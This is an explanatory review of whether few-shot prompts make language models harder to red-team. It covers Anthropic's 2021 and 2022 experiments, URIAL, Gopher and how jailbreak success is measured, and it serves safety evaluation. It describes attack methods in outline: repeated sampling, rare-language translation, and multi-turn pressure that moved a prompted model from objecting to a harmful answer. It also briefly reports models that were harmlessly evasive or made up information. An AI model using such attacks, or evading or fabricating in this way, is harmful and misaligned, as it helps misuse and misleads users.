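# Few-shot prompting as a defence: are prompted language models harder to red-team than plain ones?

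## The models compared and how attacks on them are scored

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. A few-shot prompt is a set of example exchanges that a developer puts before the user's text so that the model continues in the same manner. Researchers have used such prompts to make a model behave as a polite, harmless assistant without retraining it. Early evidence is mixed on whether this also makes the model harder to attack. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) found in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that fourteen example conversations made the output of models built by the AI company Anthropic less toxic. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) reported in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* that people whom Anthropic paid to make such models misbehave succeeded about as often with the prompt as without it.

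### From text predictor to assistant

A plain model has had only the first stage of training, in which it learned from a very large body of text to predict which token (a word or piece of a word) comes next. To generate text, the model gives every possible next token a probability, a program draws one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Because the model only continues text, it may not answer a question. In an example from *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's Gopher model continued a bare question with a first-person narrative, something like a blog post, and a list of existential questions.

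To get a conversation, a developer has to make conversation the likeliest continuation. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe how text laid out as a dialogue between a user and an assistant turns a plain model into a rudimentary assistant, although it is still only predicting text. Ganguli and colleagues gave their plain model one example conversation of three turns. Askell and colleagues had explained why some such example is needed: a completely unprompted model would be very unlikely to keep to the dialogue format or to stop at the end of its turn. So in these comparisons "unprompted" nearly always means "minimally prompted". (A test that only asks a model to finish a sentence can do without any example.)

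The two versions therefore differ less than it sounds, since one is prompted with a single example conversation and the other with fourteen. When Askell and colleagues had contractors choose between answers from the two, the fourteen-conversation version won about 56% of the time at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 53% at 52 billion. These results suggest that one example already gives much of the benefit of fourteen, but the contractors were judging helpfulness and honesty, so the results don't show whether the same is true of safety.

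### Prompts and training

People use "prompting" for several different things. Take a harmless request, how to get rid of a wasps' nest.

With a few-shot prompt, the model receives several example conversations on other topics, then the user's question, then a label that opens the assistant's turn. The model picks up the assistant's manner from the examples, without an instruction to be careful. Anthropic's 2021 HHH prompt (for helpful, honest and harmless) is a few-shot prompt made up of fourteen invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which the assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate.

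An instruction prompt has no examples. It might direct the model to mention safety precautions and refuse requests that would hurt someone, with the wasps question placed after these directions. A plain model hasn't been trained to follow directions and may treat them as more text to continue. This is one reason results for instruction prompts don't necessarily apply to few-shot prompts.

A system prompt is whatever text a developer puts before the conversation, and it can contain instructions, examples or both. Gopher's dialogue prompt contained both. It described Gopher's role and expected behaviours, including an aversion to offensive language, and then began a conversation with a fictional user.

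A safety-trained model needs no text before the wasps question. The developer has changed the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that it tends to answer that question and refuse one about poisoning a neighbour.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to change a language model. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called the preference model, learns from their choices to score answers. Further training then pushes the first model towards answers that score highly. Rejection sampling uses the same kind of score but does not change the model. It draws several answers and releases only those with the best scores. Ganguli and colleagues drew sixteen and kept two. RLHF needs a lot of computing once, during training, while rejection sampling needs extra computing for every answer.

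### Moving the prompt into the weights

A long prompt takes up room in the limited stretch of text that a model can process at once, and the model has to process it again and again. Askell and colleagues got round this with context distillation, which trains a model to behave without the prompt as it did with it. The training minimises

L(θ) = KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

Here C is the fixed prompt and X is text from a large general collection. The original model p₀ predicts X with the prompt in front of it, while p_θ, the model in training, predicts the same text without the prompt. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all outcomes x of p₀(x | C) · log[ p₀(x | C) / p_θ(x) ]. It is zero only when the two models' predictions agree, and a token adds most to it when p₀ gives that token a high probability and p_θ gives it a low one.

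Askell and colleagues ran the 52-billion-parameter model with the prompt and stored the probabilities of its fifty most likely next tokens at each position, grouping all other tokens into a fifty-first category. They then trained models of every size to match these probabilities. Half the text was general training data, and half came from questions on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site.

Context distillation tries to preserve the way a prompt changes a model's predictions, which is different from training the model on the prompt itself. Askell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. With that list in its prompt, a model predicts 64 next. Training on the list teaches the model to count, but doesn't lead it to predict 64 at the start of a new text.

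Distillation mostly succeeds in reproducing the prompted model's behaviour. Contractors preferred the prompted model to the distilled one only about 53% of the time, and Ganguli and colleagues, who made distilled variants of their prompted models, treat the two as near equivalents. The two might still respond differently to attacks, because the prompt is in the same text as the attacker's words, while the distilled behaviour is in the model's weights.

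### What counts as a success

Red-teaming is the deliberate attempt to make a model produce harmful output, in order to find and measure its failures. A static test is more limited because it runs the same inputs regardless of how the model answers or what defence it has. An adaptive attacker, human or program, uses the model's responses to adjust the next attempt. The 2021 toxicity test was static, while the human attackers in 2022 could change their approach during a conversation.

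At the end of each conversation, the attackers also rated from 0 to 4 how successful they had been at getting the assistant to say something bad. These ratings are subjective. Ganguli and colleagues had three other people rate a sample of the conversations, and agreement among all four raters was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when they reduced the ratings to success or failure.

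Their second measure used a preference model to score each of the assistant's replies for harmlessness. Each conversation received the score of its lowest-scoring reply, so one bad reply was enough to give an otherwise harmless conversation a low score. This measure is circular, because the RLHF models were trained to maximise the same score and rejection sampling used it to choose replies. The comparison of plain with prompted models largely avoids this problem.

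Most later work reports an attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that, despite its name, this is usually the share of *goals* the attacker reached, such as getting help with one particular harmful request, and not the share of attacks that worked. The two rates can differ widely. In one published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues found, two attack methods scored 89% and 31%, but the first had 392 chances per request to get a successful answer and the second had only one.

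If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. The figures below are invented. In each pair of rows, a defence has halved the success rate per attempt.

| | Per attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, no defence | 60% | 99.99% | about 100% |
| Weak model, with defence | 30% | 97% | about 100% |
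| Strong model, no defence | 2% | 18% | over 99.9% |
| Strong model, with defence | 1% | 10% | 99% |

After ten attempts, the defence makes almost no difference on the weak model. It still nearly halves the attacker's chance of success on the strong one, and that effect fades only after many more attempts. A study can therefore accurately report a large effect or almost none for the same defence, depending on the starting success rates and how many attempts it allows.

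Repetition alone greatly raises the success rate of attacks on real models too. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests in their original wording to Llama 2, a safety-trained chat model. Their stricter judge, another language model, found no successes when Llama 2 answered each request once, but found at least one success for half of the requests when Llama 2 answered each a hundred times.

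Real attempts are not independent, though, and requests are not equally hard. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, notes that cumulative success grows at different rates for near-duplicate and adaptive attempts, and recommends reporting both per-attempt and cumulative success rates. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success on every request. Ten independent attempts would then succeed at least once on about 65% of requests. If instead attempts always succeed on one request in ten and never on the rest, the average per-attempt rate is still 10%, but the cumulative rate stays at 10% however many attempts are made. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the ranking of two attack methods against GPT-4.1-mini, a safety-trained model, changed with the number of attempts.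 The method that was behind on a single attempt had overtaken the other by the fifteenth.

The measured success rate also depends on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate the request into a rarely used language. These succeeded in 96.0% of cases when the judge only checked for the absence of refusal phrases, but in 2.7% when it graded how specific and convincing the answers were. In many of the supposed successes, the model had only translated the request back into English.

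A judge that is usually right can still make two equally vulnerable models look different. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on both models and the judge is right about 80% of each model's answers. The measured success rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%, because the judge's errors lower one rate and raise the other. This matters particularly for few-shot prompts because they change the tone of a model's answers. If the judge mistakes polite harmful answers for harmless ones, the prompt will seem more protective than it is.

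Two more measures show whether a defence allows too much or refuses too much. The safe rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines or answers without helping the harm along. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests, such as the wasps question, that it declines. In July 2026, Anthropic reported both rates for Claude Opus 5, a safety-trained model. The safe rate was 96.34% with no system prompt and 98.54% with the system prompt of Anthropic's consumer product, which contains written safety instructions. The false refusal rate was also higher with the prompt, at 0.47% compared with 0.09%. The two set-ups also differed in how often the model reasoned before answering, so the prompt may not fully explain either change.

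### Three questions under one word

"Safer" can mean that a prompted model does less harm on ordinary inputs, which nobody has designed to get round the defence. The 2021 toxicity result and the Claude figures above concern this kind of safety, which static tests measure.

It can also mean that the model is harder to break, as measured by the attempts, hours or money an attacker needs. The research nonprofit FAR.AI measures this in money in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Its testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as reusable attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. Developing one that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every field tested would have cost an attacker $58. The testers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. All of these are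 safety-trained models with further safeguards around them. The 2022 experiment also tested how hard models were to break, but it used much weaker models and compared how far people got in a short conversation. Ganguli and colleagues called their result inconsistent with the 2021 one, but the two conflict only if good behaviour on fixed inputs should carry over to a conversation with someone trying to cause trouble.

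A single successful attack is enough to show that a model can be broken, which is a separate question from how much effort breaking it takes. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, although finding them now takes experts longer for some models. Askell and colleagues did not expect prompting to produce fully aligned behaviour. It is still disputed whether a few-shot prompt adds to the attacker's work and, if so, how much.

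## The case that a few-shot prompt makes a model safer

Askell and colleagues put very little work into the HHH prompt. Two of them wrote its fourteen conversations ad hoc, before the team had built any tests, and in none of the conversations does the assistant refuse a dangerous request or resist manipulation. The prompted models still often avoided harmful behaviour. This supports the view that a few-shot prompt protects a model, since some polite conversation about other things seems to have made plain models less harmful without any training.

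### Harmlessness and toxicity with the HHH prompt

The team's harmlessness test had about fifty questions, each with a better and a worse answer. To see which answer a model favoured, the researchers scored each answer a to a question q as

log[ P(a | q) / P(a) ]

This measures how much the question raises the answer's probability, so long answers aren't penalised for their length. With the prompt, models chose the harmless answer more often, and larger models tended to do better. Askell and colleagues took this as a form of generalisation, because the prompt contains no example of the behaviour being tested. With only fifty questions, however, the standard error at 80% accuracy is almost six percentage points. A model that favours the harmless answer of two may also still write a harmful answer itself.

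In the toxicity test, the models continued sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of about 100,000. The researchers drew 500 openings labelled toxic and 500 labelled non-toxic. Each model continued each opening 25 times, by up to 20 tokens, and an automatic classifier scored every continuation for toxicity from 0 to 1.

Without the prompt, average toxicity rose with model size on both toxic and non-toxic openings. The prompt lowered it on the non-toxic openings. On the toxic ones, the reduction grew with model size and became large at around 12 billion parameters. This trend is the most hopeful part of the result, since it suggests that a prompt might reduce toxicity more in later, larger models than in those studied. Distilled models did about as well as prompted ones.

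The average toxicity score in this test fell mainly because fewer continuations were very toxic, rather than because every continuation became a little milder. The scores clustered around a low value and a high one. Larger plain models had more continuations in the high cluster, and the prompt moved some of these back to the low cluster.

The prompt also did little harm to the large models' abilities. On two Python coding tests, models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better with the prompt, although smaller ones did worse.

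Askell and colleagues qualified their toxicity result, warning that people often disagree about what is toxic and that the labels used to train toxicity classifiers are biased with regard to certain minorities. They also noted that methods designed to reduce toxicity, such as further training on non-toxic text or filtering the output, can reduce it much more than their prompt did. They recommended prompting as a baseline for comparison with other methods.

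### An uncontrolled difference in the toxicity test

The paper's appendix describes a difference in setup that weakens the result further. The plain models received only the opening of a sentence. The prompted and distilled models received the same opening inside a short exchange, in which the user asks for help completing the sentence with "something non-toxic" and the assistant announces "a non-harmful completion" before the model continues the sentence.

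The prompted models had fourteen example conversations, an explicit request to avoid toxicity and a reply in which the assistant promised to comply. The plain models had none of these. Any of the three could have lowered the scores, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The distilled models got the same exchange, so their results can't separate them either. The request could also explain the trend with size, since larger models may be better at following requests.

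Testing a plain model with the exchange but without the fourteen conversations would have shown how much the conversations contributed to the toxicity result. Until someone reports that comparison, the result is evidence for the HHH prompt combined with a direct request, and that combination is partly an instruction prompt. The conversations may account for most of the effect or very little of it.

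The researchers did catch another problem of this kind. The prompted models tended to finish the sentence and then write the user's next message, typically a cheerful thank-you. These thank-yous lowered the toxicity scores by more than the prompt itself did, so the researchers stopped the models from generating them, which made the prompt look less effective.

### The same trend in Gopher

DeepMind's *Scaling Language Models* reported a similar trend in the same month, for models of up to 280 billion parameters. Gopher's dialogue prompt contains about 800 tokens of instructions and examples, and describes the assistant as "respectful, polite and inclusive". The researchers picked 2,000 questions from RealToxicityPrompts, 500 from each of four toxicity bands. They gave each question to the prompted models as the user's message and sampled 25 replies of up to 100 tokens.

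The plain models' output became more toxic as model size increased, as it had in Anthropic's experiments. With the dialogue prompt, toxicity tended to fall slightly as size increased from 117 million parameters, except on the most toxic questions. The researchers suggested that larger models may follow the prompt better, including its description of a respectful assistant.

Here too the inputs differed: the prompted models answered questions, while the plain ones continued ordinary sentence openings. The researchers therefore compared the models in each group with that group's smallest, which had 44 million parameters. This shows how toxicity changed with model size, but not how much the prompt reduced it at any given size.

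*Scaling Language Models* counts the agreement with Anthropic's result as evidence that the effect is reliable across models and toxicity classifiers. It is some evidence, since the two teams used different models, prompts and classifiers. But in both experiments, only the prompted models received a written request or description that called for inoffensive language. Both teams would have seen similar results if that wording, rather than the example conversations, had caused the effect.

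### Prompts that rival safety training

Later tests produced much larger effects. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) asked whether a prompt could replace training entirely. Their prompt, URIAL, starts with an instruction to be helpful and avoid harmful content. Three examples follow in the style of a chatbot such as ChatGPT, with a friendly opening and a closing reminder. In one, the assistant declines to help hurt someone and suggests an alternative.

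The researchers put 200 harmful requests to several plain models and had ChatGPT grade the safety of the answers from 1 to 5.

| What the model received | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question-and-answer template only | 1.57 | 1.50 | – |
| Ordinary examples, no instruction | 1.97 | – | – |
| Examples chosen to resemble each request | 2.17 | – | – |
| Instruction and one example | – | 4.88 | – |
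| Instruction and three examples | 4.29 | 4.96 | 4.92 |
| Instruction and eight examples | 4.97 | – | 5.00 |
| No such prompt, but chat or instruction training | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.75 |

On these requests, plain models with URIAL came close to the trained versions of the same models, and plain Mistral with URIAL scored higher than its trained version. A different set of three examples gave Mistral almost the same safety score, 4.93. The prompt does not seem to work by making the model refuse everything. Going from three to eight examples raised Llama 2 7B's safety score by 0.68 points and lowered its helpfulness on 800 ordinary questions by only 0.14.

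The examples' contribution to this is harder to determine. Ordinary examples without an instruction raised Llama 2 7B's score by only 0.40 points. With the 70B model, Lin and colleagues used a prompt that combined an instruction with a single example, a question about renewable energy with no refusal in it, and the score rose from 1.50 to 4.88. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but it suggests that the instruction, or perhaps the careful style of the example, mattered more than simply having examples. The study has no result for the instruction alone.

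Newer plain models respond in a similar way. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* (2025), Azmat, Abbas and colleagues at IBM Research gave 313 harmful requests to three plain models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They scored the responses from 0 (completely safe) to 1 (as harmful as possible). A prompt with an instruction to decline harmful requests and four examples of refusals cut the average score across the six categories of harm from 0.31 to 0.02 for Llama 3, from 0.39 to 0.05 for Mistral and from 0.45 to 0.03 for Granite, IBM's own model. The score fell in every category for every model. The instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 and Granite scored about the same as the prompted plain models, at 0.02 and 0.03, but the instruction-tuned Mistral scored 0.67, worse than plain Mistral with no prompt.

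These reductions are large and far too consistent to be noise. But this prompt is very different from Anthropic's. It tells the model to refuse and then shows it four refusals of requests much like those in the test. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score, and Azmat and colleagues reported no false refusal rate for the prompted models.

### Examples as evidence about the speaker

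A plain model has learned from text by very different writers, including patient teachers, trolls, customer-service staff and novelists writing villains. Inferring what kind of writer produced the text so far helps it predict what comes next. On this view, a few-shot prompt supplies evidence that the assistant in this document is polite and careful, rather than teaching the model to be harmless. The model then continues the document in keeping with that evidence.

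Bayes' rule makes the idea precise. Let S be the hypothesis that the assistant is a safe speaker, U the hypothesis that it is an unsafe one, and e₁ to eₙ the examples in the prompt. If the examples are independent once the kind of speaker is fixed, then

log[ P(S | e₁…eₙ) / P(U | e₁…eₙ) ] = log[ P(S) / P(U) ] + Σᵢ log[ P(eᵢ | S) / P(eᵢ | U) ]

The left side is the log odds that the speaker is safe, given the examples. The first term on the right is the log odds before the examples. Each example adds the logarithm of a ratio, the probability that a safe speaker would produce it divided by the probability that an unsafe one would.

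Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of a safe speaker starts at 10% and that each example is three times as likely to come from a safe speaker as from an unsafe one. The natural log-odds of a safe speaker then start at −2.2, and each example adds 1.1. Two examples bring the log-odds to zero, or even odds, and four bring the probability of a safe speaker to 90%.

With fourteen examples the odds would be more than 500,000 to 1, which is hard to believe. The mistake is to assume that the examples are independent. Conversations by the same two authors, in the same tone, repeat much of the same evidence, so the later ones should add less than the first few.

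Under this formula, an example can matter without containing a refusal. If polite, accurate speakers in the training text are also less likely to insult people or help them do harm, then politeness is indirect evidence for S. If safe and unsafe speakers would give the same answer to a question about renewable energy, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the example adds nothing. The formula is also consistent with the effect of model size if larger models are better at telling speakers apart, because each example then counts for more. Askell and colleagues offered much the same explanation, that larger models can more efficiently recognise "the implicit framing from the prompt".

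A related method puts Bayes' rule directly into the generation of text. Wingate, Shoeybi and Sorensen (2022), in *Prompt Compression and Contrastive Conditioning for Controllability and Toxicity Reduction*, ran a plain model three times for every token: on the text alone, on the text preceded by kind sentences and on the text preceded by abusive ones. If p, p⁺ and p⁻ are the three probabilities that the model gives a token, the token's new probability is proportional to

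p · [ p⁺ / (p⁺ + p⁻) ]^ω

where ω sets how strongly the examples count. A token that fits the kind sentences better than the abusive ones becomes relatively more likely. In tests on 2,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts, toxicity fell as ω rose, although the text also became less fluent.

The researchers then compressed each set of sentences into a few learned vectors, which take the place of tokens at the start of the text. The abusive set was about 900 tokens long, but a single vector often worked at least as well as the full text. This fits the view that the model forms a general impression of the speaker from the examples and needs few of the details.

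Wingate and colleagues found a weaker effect on larger models, whereas Anthropic found a stronger one. Wingate's largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, well below the size at which Anthropic's prompt began to make a large difference on toxic openings. Their method also changes how the program picks tokens, instead of only putting examples first. Either difference could explain the disagreement. Until someone tests both methods on the same range of models, it is risky to assume that prompts protect larger models better.

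Harmful examples also test the speaker account. In *emergent misalignment*, harmful answers on a narrow subject lead a model to behave badly on unrelated ones. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that harmful answers in a prompt cause this more often when the prompt presents them as behaviour to continue than when it presents them as material to consult, though the effect varies between models. The speaker account predicts that material to consult will have less effect, because a quoted document is weak evidence about who will speak next.

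There is also evidence that a plain model is already close to behaving like a polite assistant. Lin and colleagues took answers written by Llama 2's chat version and compared each token with what the plain version would have chosen at that point. The chat version's token was the plain model's first choice in 77.7% of positions and among its top three in 92.2%. Most of the differences came early in the answer. *Take Off the Training Wheels Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment* (2025) likewise concludes that a model does not always need the examples throughout its answer. If so, a prompt has to influence only the first few words, and the model will continue in the same way.

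This closeness is less reassuring than it sounds, because the words on which the two versions of Llama 2 most often differ include "cannot", "sorry" and "However", which begin refusals. A small change at the start of an answer may be enough to produce a refusal or prevent one. The user's message is also evidence about the speaker, and an attacker can choose what it contains.

### What fixed inputs leave out

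Half of the 200 requests in the URIAL test came from attack conversations that Ganguli and colleagues had published. The test used these requests as a fixed list, and nobody read Llama's answers and tried again. The toxicity tests were even less like an attack, because nobody had written their sentence openings with the prompted model in mind. In 2022, when people could respond to the answers of Anthropic's prompted models, their attacks succeeded about as often as they did against the plain models.

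An attacker needs only one bad answer, so the worst output matters as well as the average. Askell and colleagues also looked at the toxicity score of the most toxic continuation in each set of 25. On toxic openings, the prompt lowered this score for the larger models but raised it for the smaller ones.

Most of these tests also end after a single reply. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) compared plain models using URIAL with their instruction-tuned versions on MT-Bench, which tests ordinary requests over two turns. The plain models were competitive on the first turn and significantly worse on the second, possibly because URIAL contains no example of a longer conversation. The test did not measure safety, but a model that stops acting as a helpful assistant may also stop acting as a harmless one. Two of the published Gopher transcripts begin with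 the same harmful question. The prompted model avoids it throughout one transcript, but in the other it objects at first, then gives a harmful answer after one more message from the user.

Azmat and colleagues tried four kinds of attack, including encoded requests, on the three plain models, but published no attack results for the models with the few-shot prompt. Their results therefore don't show whether the large reductions they found hold up under attack.

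## The case that a few-shot prompt does not stop human attackers

The strongest evidence against the HHH prompt is a 2022 experiment by Ganguli and colleagues, in which attackers did about as well against models with the prompt as against models without it. The experiment was large enough that it would probably have detected a strong protective effect. Most of the remaining doubt is about what the experiment compared, since the "plain" models had an example conversation of their own and the "prompted" ones may not have had the prompt in their context.

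### How the experiment worked

Between November 2021 and June 2022, 324 workers in the United States made 38,961 attacks. Of these workers, 307 came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations. The other 17 came from the freelance platform Upwork and earned $20 an hour. Anthropic asked them all to "make the AI behave badly" and suggested topics, but did not define harm.

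The worker wrote a short description of each planned attack, then talked to the model, usually for one to four turns. After every message, the worker saw two replies from the same model and picked the more harmful one. This gave the worker twice as many chances to get a harmful reply, and it gave Anthropic pairs of replies with the more harmful one marked. Workers rated their own success from 0 to 4, and the ratings clustered at the two ends of the scale, with more zeros than fours. They reported success in about 35% of attacks.

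Ganguli and colleagues assigned workers to models at random without telling them which model they had. The models had 2.7, 13 or 52 billion parameters and came in four versions at each size: plain (with one example conversation), prompted (with fourteen), rejection sampling and RLHF. The last two started from the prompted model and used the same preference model.

| Attacks on each model | Plain | Prompted | Rejection sampling | RLHF |
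|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion parameters | 1,151 | 2,044 | 1,445 | 2,498 |
| 13 billion | 2,587 | 2,174 | 1,263 | 2,292 |
| 52 billion | 1,414 | 17,739 | 1,273 | 3,081 |

The largest prompted model received so many attacks because the workers' choices between its replies were used to train the preference model. The rejection-sampling and RLHF versions relied on that preference model, so workers can't have started attacking them until they had attacked the prompted one many times. The random assignment therefore can't have covered all four versions for the whole eight months. It could have covered the plain and prompted versions throughout, but it is unclear whether it did.

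### What the attackers achieved

The workers' own ratings did not differ discernibly between the plain and prompted models. The harmlessness scores, which record the worst reply in each conversation, also differed little. At 52 billion parameters, the plain model was slightly less harmful than the prompted one, which was unexpected.

The rejection-sampling model was the hardest to attack. It chose each reply from sixteen drawn from the prompted model, so a fairly harmless reply must often have been among them. But the prompt had not made such replies common enough to protect the model without a filter. Ganguli and colleagues add that the rejection-sampling models tended to be harmless by being evasive, which is an easy way to be safe but not a very useful one.

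The RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, and at 52 billion parameters they matched rejection sampling on the harmlessness score. But the trend appears only in that score, which RLHF had trained the models to maximise. The workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size for any version. Both of the stronger versions still produced some very harmful replies. In one published conversation, an RLHF model went along with the user for several turns and made up information before it refused.

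In a September 2022 policy memo, Ganguli and colleagues grouped the prompted model with the plain one as the two versions built without red-teaming data. The versions that used this data were less harmful. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the data, because those versions also had a filter or extra training that the prompted model lacked. But the grouping shows that the researchers by then expected little of the prompt alone.

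### Why the prompt helped in one test and not in the other

Ganguli and colleagues found the result surprising, given how much the same prompt had reduced toxicity in 2021. They suggest that the fixed sentence openings in the earlier test may be less adversarial than people's attacks. This is plausible, since a fixed opening has at most one chance to elicit harmful text, whereas an attacker can keep adding evidence that the assistant is not a safe speaker until the model produces some.

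The tests also differed in their baselines. The toxicity test compared fourteen example conversations with none, while the 2022 experiment compared fourteen with one. If the first polite conversation provides most of the benefit and the other thirteen add little, the prompt would look effective in the first test and useless in the second, even without human attackers.

This is probably the most serious criticism of the 2022 result as evidence about few-shot prompting in general. The natural reply is that a model that can't hold a conversation is no use as a control, and that the experiment still answers the practical question of whether a developer who already has a one-example chatbot gains any protection by adding thirteen more conversations of the same kind. It seems that the developer gains none. But the experiment can't show how much protection the first example gave. A control with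 a single conversation between two rude or careless speakers would help, since it would keep the format and remove the good example.

The toxicity test also gave the prompted models an explicit request for non-toxic text, and it measured a narrower kind of harm. A toxicity classifier looks for offensive language, whereas the workers could try to elicit anything they thought harmful. Ganguli and colleagues found that requests for advice on violence seemed to succeed more often than attempts to elicit offensive language. In a sample of attacks that reviewers tagged, those involving non-violent unethical behaviour, such as lying and cheating, had a relatively high success rate among the five most common kinds.

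Harandizadeh, Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *Risk and Response in Large Language Models*, used a clustering program to sort the released attacks by topic. They appear to have counted only a rating of 4 as a success. By their counts, on that stricter standard, attacks succeeded 28% of the time for malicious uses, 21% for discriminatory or hateful content and 18% for private or dangerous information.

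A calm, well-organised answer that helps someone cheat would get a low toxicity score, but the worker could still rate it 4. The HHH prompt may therefore have made the models less abusive but more willing to help with bad requests, since its examples show an assistant that is always helpful and never refuses. These two effects could cancel out in the overall success rate. Nobody seems to have tested this, although the released data could be used to compare the plain and prompted models separately for insults and for harmful advice.

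### Whether the attackers faced the prompt itself

Ganguli and colleagues do not say how many of the attacks on the prompted models were really on context-distilled variants, which behave as if the prompt were there. Nearly all of them may have been. Harandizadeh and colleagues label the prompted version "distilled" in their breakdown of the data, and their attack counts for it add up to 21,957, exactly the total for the three prompted models in the original study. If the label is right, the workers attacked models that had no example conversations in front of the user's text.

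How much this matters depends on how well distillation copies the prompt's effect. Distillation copies that effect well on ordinary inputs, so it is hard to believe that the live prompt would have given strong protection when the distilled one gave none.

The text on which Askell and colleagues trained the distilled models presumably includes few attempts to provoke an assistant. The training loss is an average over that text, so a distilled model could copy the prompted one badly in rare, hostile conversations with little effect on the loss. The tests that show the two to be equivalent all used fixed inputs or cooperative users. Relying on them here means assuming that good behaviour on such inputs carries over to attacks, which the 2022 experiment gives reason to doubt.

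The experiment also tested only one prompt, which contains no refusals. A few-shot prompt with refusals might do better, and later studies have tried including them. So the experiment doesn't show that few-shot prompts in general fail against people. It is evidence against a narrower idea, encouraged by the 2021 results, that a model that picks up a pleasant personality from its examples will also avoid harmful output when someone tries to elicit it.

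### Disagreement over what counts as success

Three reviewers later rated 500 conversations with the largest prompted model and 500 with the largest RLHF model. Agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker was low. Fleiss's kappa was 0.49 even when Ganguli and colleagues counted ratings of 3 and 4 as success and the rest as failure. Among the reviewers alone, kappa was 0.55. If about 35% of conversations count as successes, at a kappa of 0.49 two raters agree on roughly 77% of conversations, compared with about 55% by chance.

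*STAR* (2024), a paper on red-teaming methods, cites this disagreement as a known problem and warns against settling it by majority vote. Raters' race, gender and region influence what they find objectionable, so a vote can discard a minority's judgement along with the noise. The attackers in 2022 were not especially varied; 82% of the 115 who answered a demographic survey were white.

Could the disagreement have hidden a real effect of the prompt? Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula that helps here. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of true successes that a rater recognises and f the share of failures that the rater wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is then

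t·α + f·(1 − α)

If raters recognise a fraction t of successes and miscount a fraction f of failures as successes, and these rates are the same for both models, the measured difference between the models is (t − f) times the true difference. Raters who recognise 80% of successes, miscount 10% of failures and make their errors independently would produce a kappa of about 0.49 at a measured success rate of 35%. With these raters, a true difference of ten points would be measured as seven, so noise of this kind would shrink a large effect but not hide it.

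Errors that differ between the models would distort the comparison more. Workers may judge a reply by what they have come to expect. Someone who has spent an hour with a very polite assistant might rate a mildly rude answer 4, but rate the same answer 2 if it came from a cruder model. That would make the prompt look less protective than it is. The reviewers had not made the attacks themselves, so they could have checked for this, but they rated no conversations with a plain model.

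### A preference model trained on one side of the comparison

The harmlessness score does not depend on the workers' moods, but it has a different weakness. The preference model that produced it was trained only on attacks on the largest prompted model, so it learned to distinguish that model's better replies from its worse ones. It then scored plain models by the same standard, though their style may have been quite different.

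Such a mismatch can make equally vulnerable models look different, or hide a real difference between models. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) had eight automatic judges score the same answers from two safety-trained models, Llama 2 and Llama 3. Under one automated attack, a human annotator found nearly equal success rates, 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. One judge's rates were 4.4% and 1.9%, and another's were 3.5% and 7.7%. The first judge missed many of Llama 3's harmful answers to requests for misinformation. The second flagged Llama 3's refusals, mostly because they mentioned bombs or weapons. Each judge misjudged a kind of answer that one model gave more often than the other.

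A similar problem might explain the odd result at 52 billion parameters. The preference model was trained on conversations with the largest prompted model to give a lower score to whichever reply the worker had picked as more harmful. If the recorded conversations contain the picked replies, as seems likely, the preference model later scored many of the replies it had been trained to mark down. This would make the prompted model look worse at that size and at no other, which is the pattern Ganguli and colleagues call counter-intuitive. They could test this conjecture by scoring conversations that they had left out of the training data, but outsiders can't, because Anthropic did not release the preference model.

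The main reply to this criticism is that the workers' ratings, which do not depend on the preference model, also show no difference between plain and prompted models. The two measures are correlated but can go wrong for different reasons, so together they are better evidence that the prompt had no strong effect than either would be alone.

### How large an effect the experiment could have missed

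A finding of "no discernible difference" can mean that the prompt does nothing or that the experiment was too small to detect what it does. The number of attacks gives a rough idea of which is more likely. If n₁ attacks on the plain model and n₂ on the prompted one each succeed independently with probability p, the standard error of the difference in success rates is

√[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times as large. With p at 35%, the largest models have a standard error of √[0.35 × 0.65 × (1/1,414 + 1/17,739)], or 1.32 percentage points, and a margin of 2.6 points.

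The large number of attacks on the largest prompted model barely narrows the margin. Even with an unlimited number, the margin would be 2.5 points, because the plain model received only 1,414 attacks. The choice of success rate also matters little. The 35% is an average over all four versions, and the rate for the plain and prompted models may have been higher. A rate of 50% gives the widest margins, which would be 3.6, 2.9 and 2.7 points for the three sizes.

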